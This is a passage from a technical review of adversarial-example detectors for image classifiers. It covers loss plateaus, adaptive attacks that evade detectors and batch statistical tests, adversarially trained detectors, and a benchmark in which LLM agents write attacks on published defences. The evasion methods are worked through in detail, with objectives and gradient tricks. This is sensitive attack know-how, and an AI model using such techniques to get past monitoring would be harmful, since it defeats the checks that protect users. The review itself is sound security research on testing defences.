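The weights can be moving toward a solution even while the loss stays flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parities, where the label depends on only k of the n bits. With n up to 30 and k up to 4, they tried 15 network configurations with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which the network solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. In most configurations, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly.

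None of the million trials succeeded almost immediately, though a few should have if the networks were searching at random. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on the random choice of training examples.

Barak and colleagues instead found a small, steady signal. When a single unit starts with equal weights, its average gradient is slightly larger on the relevant bits than on the others. If k of the n bits are relevant, the gap is proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2), so finding them takes roughly n^(k−1) examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For 50 bits, that is about 2,500 examples when three are relevant and about 2 × 10¹⁵ when ten are.

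These results agree with the gradient-variance theorem. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target can be as large as G/140, which is small but usable. For an unrestricted parity on 30 bits, that part is at most G/32,768.

Their analysis of a simplified network shows why a small signal can produce a long plateau. The network multiplies k sums together, each with one relevant weight v, and that weight grows at the rate

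dv/dt = v^(k−1)

With k = 4 and a start at v = 1, v takes 99% of the total time to grow from 1 to 10, then grows without limit in the remaining 1%. Until v is large compared with the combined effect of the irrelevant weights, the network's answers are close to random guesses. Barak and colleagues prove that for large inputs, the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all the time before success.

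They revealed the progress by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily during the plateau and looked different when they trained on noise. Anyone whose detector is stuck at a loss of 0.693 could make the same comparison by training a second copy on shuffled labels. If the weights move the same way in both runs, there is little sign that longer training will help.

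Plateaus also occur in transformers, the type of network behind language models. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss hardly changed, but the share of attention on the correct numbers rose noticeably. (Attention determines which earlier numbers the network uses for each output.)

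The model learned faster when Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct numbers by ten from the start, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. Training with the final attention weights already in place removed the plateau almost entirely, but supplying the final weights of other parts of the network did not, so in this task one slow component held back the rest. In a detector, the slow component might be the filters that remove the picture's content. That would fit the success of fixed high-pass filters in steganalysis, but the transformer experiments don't test it.

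### Hard problems without bad local minima

A network can be hard to train even when its loss surface has no traps. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues proved this in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) for tree tensor networks, which are tree-shaped networks whose units combine the outputs of their branches by multiplying and adding. These networks can represent every parity function, so gradient descent cannot learn all their possible targets in a reasonable number of steps.

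Furman and colleagues prove that every local minimum in such a network is a global minimum, provided that its weights are the smallest that give the same outputs. Without that condition, there is still a path from any imperfect setting of the weights to a lower loss, and the loss never rises along it. They checked the two main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

They suggest that very flat saddle points cause the difficulty instead. For the parity of all n bits, they examine the point where every weight is ½. The network then outputs ½ for every input, like a detector that has learned nothing. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most

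C · r^(n/2 + 1)

where C is a constant. At an ordinary saddle point the loss falls roughly with r², so a move of 0.1 can lower it by an amount on the order of 0.01. With 16 bits the limit is C × 10⁻⁹. A route downhill exists, but the surface near the saddle is so flat that gradient descent may take extremely long to find it.

The result applies only to the squared loss averaged over all inputs, and it requires a network that can represent the target exactly. Furman and colleagues show that dropping conditions can bring back bad local minima, which earlier work found in some ordinary nonlinear networks. They also don't prove that the flat saddle causes the hardness. The hardness theorem concerns an unknown subset of bits, but the saddle example uses all the bits, so a designer could build that target into the starting weights.

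### Local optimum or plateau

When a detector stays at chance on both its training images and new ones, the theory suggests that it is more likely to be on a plateau than in a local optimum. The logistic detector can spend hundreds of batches near a loss of 0.693, even though its loss surface is convex and so has no bad local optima. In the parity experiments, the gradient carries too little information to lead to the answer, even if nothing traps the weights. Work on tree tensor networks also shows that a hard problem can remain hard after bad local minima are removed.

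The steganalysis experiments support this diagnosis. In Butora and colleagues' work, SRNet needed pairs to start learning from random weights. In a network without batch normalisation, pairing makes the gradient less noisy but doesn't change the average loss surface. If pairing gets such a network to start learning, the network was stuck because the slope was too faint to follow, not because it was in a local optimum. SRNet does use batch normalisation, though, so pairing also changed what the network computed, and the evidence is suggestive rather than decisive.

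If noise hides a usable gradient, larger batches, paired examples and longer training should all help. If the gradient is too small even without noise, a stronger starting signal or an intermediate target is a better choice, because both change the gradient. Metzen and colleagues' ε = 400 detector is more likely to have hit a plateau than a local optimum, but we can't rule out overfitting without seeing its training loss.

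## Tests by attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attack tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector in a single gradient search, so it needs one objective that rewards both. Metzen and colleagues tried this on their own CIFAR-10 detector. Their attacker looks for an image that maximises

(1 − σ) · J_cls(x, y) + σ · J_det(x, 1)

where J_cls is the classifier's loss on the correct label y and J_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". The weight σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much effort goes into evading the detector. At σ = 0 the attack is static. At σ = 1 the attacker can win by leaving the image alone, so Metzen and colleagues counted only images that the classifier got wrong.

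Each round of the attack combines the signs of the two gradients:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · [(1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det)])

If the signs agree for a colour value, the same change serves both aims, and the value moves by the full step α. If they disagree and σ is below ½, the value still moves in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, but only by (1 − 2σ)α, which is a fifth of a step at σ = 0.4.

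With a budget of one brightness step, attacks with σ = 0.3 or σ = 0.4 brought the detector close to chance and the classifier below 30% accuracy. Static attacks that lowered the classifier's accuracy this much had left the detector more than 80% accurate.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the designers then change the detector to stop that attack, they need to test it again with a new attack that takes the change into account.

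### Ten detectors, all defeated

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much weaker than their designers had believed, even against a static attack, and none withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge.

Their method for detectors with a separate network was to merge detector and classifier into one function G with an extra class. For the N real classes, G gives the classifier's own scores Z_F. For the extra class it gives

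G(x)_(N+1) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max Z_F(x)

where Z_D is the detector's raw score, which is positive when it flags the image. Suppose the highest class score is 10. If Z_D is 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If Z_D is −0.2, it scores 8 and loses. Any image that G puts in a wrong *real* class therefore fools both networks, and Carlini and Wagner could run their usual smallest-perturbation attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier.

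That attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so the useful measure of a detector is how much it increases the size of that perturbation. The table gives average ℓ2 distances from the original image.

| Detector | Data | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
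| Network on an inner layer (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Feature density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The 34% increase in distance for the inner-layer network raises the average change per colour value only from about 0.8 to about 1.0 brightness steps, both too small to see. On CIFAR-10, the detectors with an extra class or a separate network raised the distance by less than 5%.

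The dropout detector did best, increasing the distance needed to evade detection on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1, or roughly five brightness steps per colour value. Carlini and Wagner consider it the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break, although their changes to the CIFAR-10 images were still imperceptible. On MNIST the perturbations that defeated the dropout and density detectors were large enough for people to begin to notice.

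Attackers could defeat three other defenses without an elaborate loss function. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector looks for unusual weight on the last principal components, so the attacker changes only the earlier ones. Bhagoji and colleagues' classifier uses only the first few components. Its most robust version, which kept 25, was nearly three times as hard to fool as the version that kept all 784, but still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network. Li and Li's method blurs the image by averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels. This amounts to adding a convolutional layer, and attacking the network with that layer included took no extra distortion.

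Carlini and Wagner report only static attacks on the remaining two detectors, Li and Li's chain of classifiers and the group test based on maximum mean discrepancy, but these were enough to defeat both.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested whether several weak detectors work better together. The attacks targeted feature squeezing, which combines several ways of simplifying an image, and an ensemble of other recent detectors. They defeated all of them with low distortion, and the ensembles were not much harder to evade than their individual members.

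### Attackers without access to the detector

To test an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half. The defender trained on one half, and the attacker trained a substitute of the same design on the other.

On MNIST, images made for the substitute got past Grosse and colleagues' extra class 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3. The same procedure worked equally often against an undefended classifier at a distance of 5.1, so the defence added only 4% to the distortion. With the inner-layer design, 84% of barely misclassified images transferred from one detector to the other. Pushing the images further into the wrong class raised this to 98% but increased the distortion by 28%. Against dropout, 90% transferred, rising to 98% when the distance increased from 3.68 to 4.23. An attacker could evade the density detector with only 5% of the training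 data, none of which the defender had used.

The dropout detector did comparatively well because its random choices are unknown even to an attacker with perfect knowledge, who has to find an image that works for nearly all of them. This is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. Dropout removed most of the advantage of full access, but it did not make limited-knowledge attacks much harder.

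These attackers knew the detector's design and had as much data as the defender in most of the tests. Transfer attacks are much less reliable when the attacker knows less. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and that a shared network design is not enough for attacks to transfer reliably if the two networks started from different weights. Keeping a detector secret may therefore give some protection, but how much depends on how well the attacker can approximate it.

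### When the attacker's search stalls

Adaptive attacks use gradient descent, so they can get stuck in the same ways as a detector in training. This happened to Carlini and Wagner with dropout. That detector's score is the variance of the outputs over about 30 random runs:

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. Carlini and Wagner first put U into the merged function G in place of the detector's score, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images.

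They traced the failure to a mismatch in scale between U, which depends on probabilities, and the rest of their loss, which depends on logits. With the other logits fixed, the slope of a probability p against its own logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, 2,500 times smaller. The attack balances its terms with a single constant c, and no value of c works in both cases.

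Carlini and Wagner's second attack did not use U. They drew several copies of the network, each with its own fixed set of units switched off, and summed the usual logit-based loss over all of them. If every copy puts an image in the target class, a new random copy probably will too, and that agreement makes U small even though the attack never minimises it directly. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. Based on their first attack alone, they would have reported that the detector was moderately good.

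In that case the problem was the attacker's loss. A defence can also make attacks fail by hiding or distorting the gradients they follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. The most extreme example is a classifier rather than a detector. Xiao and colleagues built networks in which each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss is a series of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient is accurate only within the plateau where it is computed.

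Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network of this kind and 50.0% for one also trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues ran standard PGD for 400 steps and found that it seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second.

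This is similar to using larger batches to get a detector off a plateau, since in both cases averaging reveals a trend that single gradients obscure. But the attacker is often in a better position, because an attacker can search again for each image and needs only one result that works, while the detector's designers have to find one set of weights that works for all images.

### Better attacks on newer detectors

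By 2020 most defence papers included an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had passed such a test, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the reported figure. They used well-known tools, and concluded that the original tests had missed the weaknesses because of how their designers had applied those tools.

One of the thirteen was a detector by Roth and colleagues that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the scores of the other classes rise relative to the predicted one. Standard attacks give themselves away here for opposite reasons. PGD produces images about which the classifier is abnormally confident. Smallest-perturbation attacks produce images so close to a class boundary that a little noise changes the label. An informed attacker can aim between the two by choosing a natural image xₜ from another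 class and minimising

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖₂²

so that the altered image x′ has about the same logits as a real member of the wrong class. Roth and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 71.4% at a budget of 8 brightness steps. The logit-matching attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its images, or 10% in a more expensive version with ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over random noise, the detector caught none.

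Hu and colleagues designed a detector to close this gap. It checks that an image's classification is stable under noise and that an attack can change the label within a few steps, as it usually can for natural images. They tested the detector against an attack that minimised a loss with four terms. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could minimise all four together, so they used none of them. They made a high-confidence adversarial image and searched along the straight line from it back to the original for a point that passed both checks. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

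Detectors for other media have done no better. One for speech recognition transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues defeated it, which required raising the median size of the largest change from 41 to 46 on a scale with 65,536 levels.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) looked for a more general way to fix stalled attacks. The usual adaptive loss is L + λg, where L is the classifier's loss on the attacker's target class, g is the detector's score and λ is a fixed weight. If λ is too large, the search pushes the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. If λ is too small, the search pushes the image far into the wrong class, but the detector flags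 it. They call this perturbation waste, because the attacker has used part of the allowed perturbation on a goal already met. There may be no single λ that suits both the start and the end of one search.

Their selective attack has no λ. At each step it lowers L if the classifier doesn't yet give the target class, and lowers g if it does. This can still go back and forth when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so their orthogonal attack removes the part of one gradient that affects the other:

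u = ∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) · ∇g

A small step against u lowers L and leaves the detector's score g almost unchanged. For example, if ∇L = (1, 0) and ∇g = (−0.8, 0.6), a step against ∇L lowers L by 1 per unit of distance but raises g by 0.8. Here u = (0.36, 0.48), and a step against it lowers L by 0.6 per unit without raising g.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The honeypot defence plants artificial weaknesses in a classifier and detects attacks that exploit them. Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The other two were Tian and colleagues' sensitivity-inconsistency detector and the steganalysis features of Liu and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of attacks that made the classifier output the attacker's chosen wrong class and went undetected, with the detection threshold set for 5%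 false positives.

| Detector | Best earlier attack | New attack, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13 | 83 | 100 |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9 | 93 | 100 |
| Steganalysis features | 3 | 99 | 100 |

The first two columns are for the same budget, about 2.5 brightness steps. At the usual 8 steps, between 62% and 98% of attacks still got through when the detector's threshold was strict enough to reject half of all clean images.

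Against dense-layer analysis, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time at the smaller budget, while the orthogonal attack succeeded only 37% of the time. Testing with the orthogonal attack alone would have made the detector seem far more robust than it was.

Liu and colleagues claimed that attackers can't directly run gradient attacks on their steganalysis detector, whose features count how often each pair of neighbouring pixel differences occurs. These counts change in jumps, but Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counting with a smooth approximation and followed its gradient. They attacked a modified version of the published detector, with only the smaller of its two feature sets and a neural network in place of the original group of linear classifiers. Their result is good evidence that the smaller set gives no protection by itself, but weaker evidence about the larger one.

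### Testing inputs in batches

All these detectors judge one image at a time. A statistical test on a whole batch can add up many faint signals, which might leave an attacker less room. Grosse and colleagues' original batch test used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is easy to calculate from a similarity function κ:

MMD² = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(y, y′)] − 2·E[κ(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are clean images, and y and y′ are images from the batch under test. If the two groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. After this test missed even static attacks, Carlini and Wagner argued that statistical tests would not work without significant changes.

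Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, replied that the earlier test had used MMD badly. The standard Gaussian similarity function was too limited, so they replaced it with one that includes a deep network. They also tuned the test for its power to detect a difference, which nobody had done. Finally, they switched to a resampling method that doesn't assume adversarial images are independent of one another, as the earlier test had, because that assumption may be false. The improved test, SAMMD, works very well on static attacks. In a later comparison by Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, SAMMD detected every batch from three standard attacks once the batches contained 30 to 50 adversarial images.

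Gao's team had also tested SAMMD against an adaptive attack of their own and considered it secure. Kaya and colleagues showed that it was not. MMD is differentiable, so an attacker can minimise it directly. Their attack alters 250 images together and minimises

γ · Σᵢ MMDᵢ(clean images, altered images) + Σⱼ L(xⱼ′, tⱼ)

The first sum runs over the classifier's layers and keeps the altered batch statistically close to clean images at each one. The second sum is the classification loss, which pushes each altered image xⱼ′ towards its target class tⱼ.

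The attack had to cover every layer. When Kaya and colleagues attacked only the layer that SAMMD examines, SAMMD failed, but similar tests on most earlier layers still detected between 80% and 100% of batches. Logit matching, which had beaten Roth and colleagues' detector, didn't work either. Its counterpart at inner layers copies the features of one natural image at a time, which made each altered image look normal on its own, but at most layers a batch test still caught over 60% of the resulting batches.

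Raising the weight γ makes the images harder to detect but less likely to fool the classifier. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and γ = 32, 97% of the images fooled the classifier, and SAMMD flagged 6% of batches of 300, close to its 5% false alarm rate. At γ = 128, it flagged 0.3% of batches, but only 58% of the images fooled the classifier. SAMMD detected 78% of batches when it had 1,000 images to test and another 1,000 for tuning, so the two distributions still differed. An attacker without access to the classifier did much worse. Images made using one ResNet-50 fooled another 46% of the time, and a test on the most revealing layer flagged 84% of batches of 100.

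The same images evaded detectors that examine one input at a time, although Kaya and colleagues had not tailored the attack to any of them. Feinman and colleagues' density detector had a false positive rate of 40% when set to catch 95% of PGD images, and 95% when set to catch the same share of the new images, which is no better than random guessing. For Roth and colleagues' detector, the rate rose from 56% to 88%.

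The latest reply is from June 2026. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD looks for the wrong thing. It mainly compares the centres of two distributions in feature space, whereas adversarial images may differ more in how widely their features spread and how unstable they are. Their test measures both. For the spread they define

V = E[κ(x, x)] − E[κ(x, x′)]

on the classifier's features, which is small when images resemble one another and larger when they are dispersed. The square of the difference in V between the clean reference images and the batch is the first statistic. For the instability, they add random noise to each image several times, record how its features vary together, and compare these patterns between the two groups. USAD combines the two statistics in a way that allows for their correlation. It then sets its threshold by repeatedly shuffling the clean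 and tested images together, which provably keeps the false alarm rate on clean batches at or below 5%.

USAD detected every batch of ten static PGD images with a budget of 4 brightness steps, while SAMMD detected 29% of the batches. Zhou and colleagues then ran PGD attacks that also minimise the test statistic. The table gives the percentage of adversarial batches detected under these adaptive attacks.

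| Statistic | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 18.6 | 32.6 | 61.4 |
| Instability only | 38.8 | 71.4 | 91.4 |
| USAD (both) | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100 |

This result is much better than any earlier batch test's, but SAMMD also looked secure until another team attacked it, and USAD's designers wrote these attacks themselves. If their attack combines its two aims in a fixed proportion, it may waste perturbation in the way Bryniarski and colleagues described. The budget was also half the usual one for CIFAR-10. A larger budget would give the attacker more room to satisfy both aims, but the result at 8 steps could be better or worse.

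Attackers also need not send adversarial images in bulk. Under a *static* attack, USAD detected 90% of batches of 50 when 20 of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when ten were. The spread statistic alone detected 78% of the batches with ten, so adding the second statistic reduced detection. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, about 95% of batches of 50 contain no adversarial images and nearly all the rest contain just one. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch, 100,000 clean inputs in batches of ten would produce up to 500 false alarms, and ordinary changes in the kind of images users submit can also trigger the test. Zhou and colleagues therefore present USAD as a monitor that alerts an operator to look more closely, not as a replacement for detectors that judge single images.

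### Automating the attacker

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert work for each new defence. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could replace this work, since anyone can build a weak defence that stops a particular known attack. AI agents differ from tools that follow a fixed procedure because they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark for such agents. They searched almost all of 612,495 research papers for defences against adversarial examples and ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, including some detectors. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent gets the paper, the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return altered versions of the images. An attack succeeds if it lowers the defence's accuracy below half its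 accuracy on clean images.

In the tests published in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of 51 defences (21%). It also broke 13 of the 24 simplified defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified defences (75%) but only 13% of those in the research code. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Carlini and colleagues also recorded where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the 51 research implementations. It got 31 of them to run in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22, but it used those gradients to build a working one-step attack on only 13 and a working iterative attack on 11. It failed on half of the defences with gradients because it couldn't find a useful direction in which to change the input. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never worked out how to get round the masking.

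### What success and failure prove

An attack on an image succeeds if it finds a version within the perturbation budget that the classifier gets wrong and the detector doesn't flag. Anyone can confirm a success by running both models on the result. If attackers succeed on 98% of images, robust accuracy with detection is at most 2% for that detector at that budget and threshold, and no later experiment can raise that limit. The main thing to check is whether the attackers tested the real detector or a reconstruction of it, as with the steganalysis features.

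If an attack fails, either E(x) is empty or the search missed its members. The 60% detection rate in the first dropout experiment was due entirely to missed members. Trying several attacks helps, provided evaluators count an image as lost when *any* of them succeeds. Suppose two attacks each fool a system on half of the images, but on different halves. Reporting accuracy against the single best attack gives 50%, but the correct figure is 0%. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring by the best attack on each image.

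An attack's failure is more convincing evidence for a defence if the attack passes several checks. An adaptive attack should do clearly better than a static one. When it doesn't, as Tramèr and colleagues found in one paper's own tests, it probably doesn't suit the defence. An attack with a very large perturbation budget should nearly always succeed. Gradient-free attacks, which only query the model, shouldn't beat gradient-based ones. More steps and new starting points should change little. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a set of detectors trained on attacked images, they could not bring accuracy to zero. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered it by only one percentage point, and the defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. They concluded that a much stronger attack was unlikely. Ruling one out would take a proof that covers every perturbation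 within the budget.

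## Detectors trained against informed attackers

The main response to adaptive attacks is to train a detector on attacks against itself. The detectors that Tramèr and colleagues could not reduce to zero accuracy were trained this way. A fixed detector fails because an attacker can search for images it misses, so designers run that search during training and teach the detector to flag the images they find.

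In symbols, training looks for detector weights φ that solve

min over φ of E[ ℓ(D(x), 0) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(D(x + δ), 1) ]

Here D is the detector with weights φ, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and the labels are 0 for clean and 1 for adversarial. The maximum covers only perturbations δ that also fool the classifier. The worst δ changes every time the weights do, whereas static training keeps δ fixed throughout.

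No one can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with an attack. If the attack returns the perturbation δ_A, then

ℓ(D(x + δ_A), 1) ≤ max over δ of ℓ(D(x + δ), 1)

Training lowers the detector's loss on the adversarial images that the training attack finds, but a determined attacker is limited only by the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. A detector can lower its training loss by learning to recognise adversarial images, or merely by making it hard for that particular attack to find images that fool it.

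### Attacks generated during training

Metzen and colleagues froze the classifier and trained the detector on new attacks generated for every batch. They changed each training image with probability one half, using the joint attack on classifier and detector. They drew the weight σ, which divides the attacker's effort between the two, at random between 0 and 1. After each training step, the next batch's attacks targeted the updated detector. The attack used steps of a quarter of a brightness level because larger steps did not work well.

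On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to one brightness step, the hardened detector kept detectability above 70% at every σ tested, while the fixed detector fell close to chance at some values. If a detector is 70% accurate on both clean and adversarial images, and one input in 1,000 is an attack, it raises about 430 false alarms for each attack it catches.

Metzen and colleagues ran this test themselves, with the same kind of attack as in training and an eighth of the usual budget. They suggest two reasons for the improvement. Fewer images may fool both networks, or those that do may have become "increasingly non-regular and difficult to find" by gradient descent. The second would be gradient masking, which a better search could overcome. Carlini and Wagner defeated a detector of the same design, but they had trained it on attacks that didn't try to fool it, so their result doesn't show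 how well the hardened version would resist attack.

### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector for each class. (The same work also has the title *GAT*.) The detector for class k learns to accept genuine members of k and reject everything else, including images altered to look like members. Its loss is

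E over x outside k [ max over δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), 0) ] + E over x in k [ ℓ(h(x), 1) ]

where h is the detector's output and 1 now means "genuine member of k". The training is asymmetrical because the attack alters only the images from outside the class.

A real attacker would also have to make the classifier output k. Yin and colleagues drop that condition, which gives the attacker more freedom and can only raise the maximum. A detector that withstood every such attack would therefore withstand the real ones too. However, it must also learn to reject altered images that would never have fooled the classifier.

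They built two systems from these detectors. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. The generative system uses only the detectors. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is low.

In Yin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8 brightness steps, the first two detectors had areas under the curve of 0.923 and 0.955 against the 40-step attack used in training. Against a 500-step attack, the areas were still 0.920 and 0.950. Evading detection took an average ℓ2 distance of 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the dropout detector that had done best in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Yin and colleagues describe their method as providing a performance guarantee, but they showed only that the attacks they tried failed, which doesn't prove that other attacks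 would fail too.

Tramèr and colleagues expected the released CIFAR-10 detectors to withstand their re-test, but found a flaw in the attack that the detectors' designers had used. Suppose the classifier already labels a perturbed picture of a truck as a ship. The attack then needs to fool only the ship detector. The original attack instead raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest, perhaps the one for frogs, and so used up its budget on a detector that didn't matter. The attack on the generative system had a related problem, since it could raise all ten scores equally and leave the predicted class unchanged.

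The new attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately. It made the system output the target class, then raised the score of that class's detector, and kept the best of the nine results. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack reduced the integrated system's robust accuracy from 30% to 11% and the generative system's from 55% to 37%.

An ordinary classifier trained on adversarial images beats even the higher figure. In Yin and colleagues' own tests, such a classifier labeled about 47% of attacked images correctly at this budget, and it never rejects a clean image.

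Tramèr and colleagues also suspect a gap in the training. When the attack alters an image of a truck, the other nine detectors learn to reject the altered image, but the truck detector never learns to keep accepting it. The researchers suggest training all ten detectors on every attacked image.

### RADAR and its near-perfect scores

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, trained detectors against the orthogonal attack, which Bryniarski and colleagues had developed to evade detectors. Their method, RADAR, starts with a detector already trained to spot static PGD images. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains the detector for 20 more passes on batches that are half clean images and half images altered by the orthogonal attack, with a budget of 16 brightness steps.

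The tests covered six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 classes from ImageNet. Before the extra training, the orthogonal attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on CIFAR-10 84% of the time on average, at a false positive rate of 5%. Afterwards it succeeded 1% of the time. On the other two data sets, its success rate fell from 98% to zero.

The designers ran these tests themselves, using the attack from training and its close relative, the selective attack. The tests must have missed adversarial images, because the attacks succeeded less often as the perturbation budget grew. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so it can't lower the best possible attack's success rate. At some budget below 16 steps, the orthogonal attack beat at least one detector on 17% of images. Those images would also count as successes at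 16 steps, yet the highest success rate reported there is 5%.

The attack's step size may be part of the reason. Lapid and colleagues give it as 0.03, or nearly 8 brightness levels, which is almost half the training budget. If they kept that step size when they tested a budget of 0.01, each step was three times the whole budget. An attack with steps this large may skip over the small regions where both networks fail.

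They also found that the attacker's loss levelled off at values orders of magnitude higher than before RADAR, when it had dropped to zero within a few steps. They interpret this as robustness, but gradient masking would produce the same pattern. One check that takes little compute would be to start each large-budget search from the images that had already succeeded at a smaller budget. RADAR's reported robust accuracy of 99.8% at 8 steps would also imply, in principle, a much more robust classifier, which is another reason for an independent test.

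### A verifier that learns the original label

The verifier in *Learning to Verify*, from November 2026, has much more modest results and a more varied set of tests. Vashagh and Razavi-Far start it as a copy of the classifier and train it on attacks that minimise

ℓ(f(u), r) − ℓ(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

where u is the altered image, f the classifier, g the verifier, y the correct class and r the wrong class the attacker wants. The first term pulls the classifier towards r, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct answer. The third makes the image's inner activations resemble those of genuine members of r. For this purpose, the researchers select up to 256 activations per class that best separate genuine members from impostors, and call them the class's signature.

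The verifier is trained to give the attacked image its *original* label, so it is a second, robust classifier. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the verifier, with a threshold set for about 5% false positives.

| Data set | PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps | Carlini-Wagner attack, ℓ2 budget of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | 56.9 | 94.5 |
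| STL-10 | 51.3 | 37.6 |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran all these attacks with knowledge of the verifier. Two other ℓ∞ attacks not used in training gave nearly the same results as PGD, which makes it less likely that the verifier only learned to resist one search procedure. On the same data sets, informed attacks got past four simpler detectors 97% to 100% of the time.

The ℓ2 results may not reflect a failure to generalise, because the budgets are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, the 8-step budget allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74, so an attacker with a budget of 3.0 can make much larger changes. STL-10 photographs are normally 96 × 96 pixels. At that size, a distance of 3.0 spread evenly over the image changes each value by under 5 brightness steps, compared with about 14 on CIFAR-10. The larger images may explain much of the better result on STL-10.

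The ℓ∞ figures could still understate what an attacker can do, because each attack targeted one wrong class chosen in advance. An attacker who would accept any wrong class could try all nine, as Tramèr and colleagues did against Yin and colleagues' detectors.

### Forgetting old attacks

When a detector and an attacker keep adapting to each other, they can cycle between the same strategies. Suppose the attacker can evade the detector with either of two patterns. The detector learns to spot the first, so the attacker switches to the second. If learning the second makes the detector miss the first again, the attacker switches back. The training loss can rise and fall indefinitely without the detector learning to spot both patterns.

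Metzen and colleagues warned of this risk, which they called oscillation and unlearning, but reported that their training converged stably. Drawing σ at random probably helped, because it kept both attacks aimed mainly at the classifier and attacks aimed mainly at the detector in the training data.

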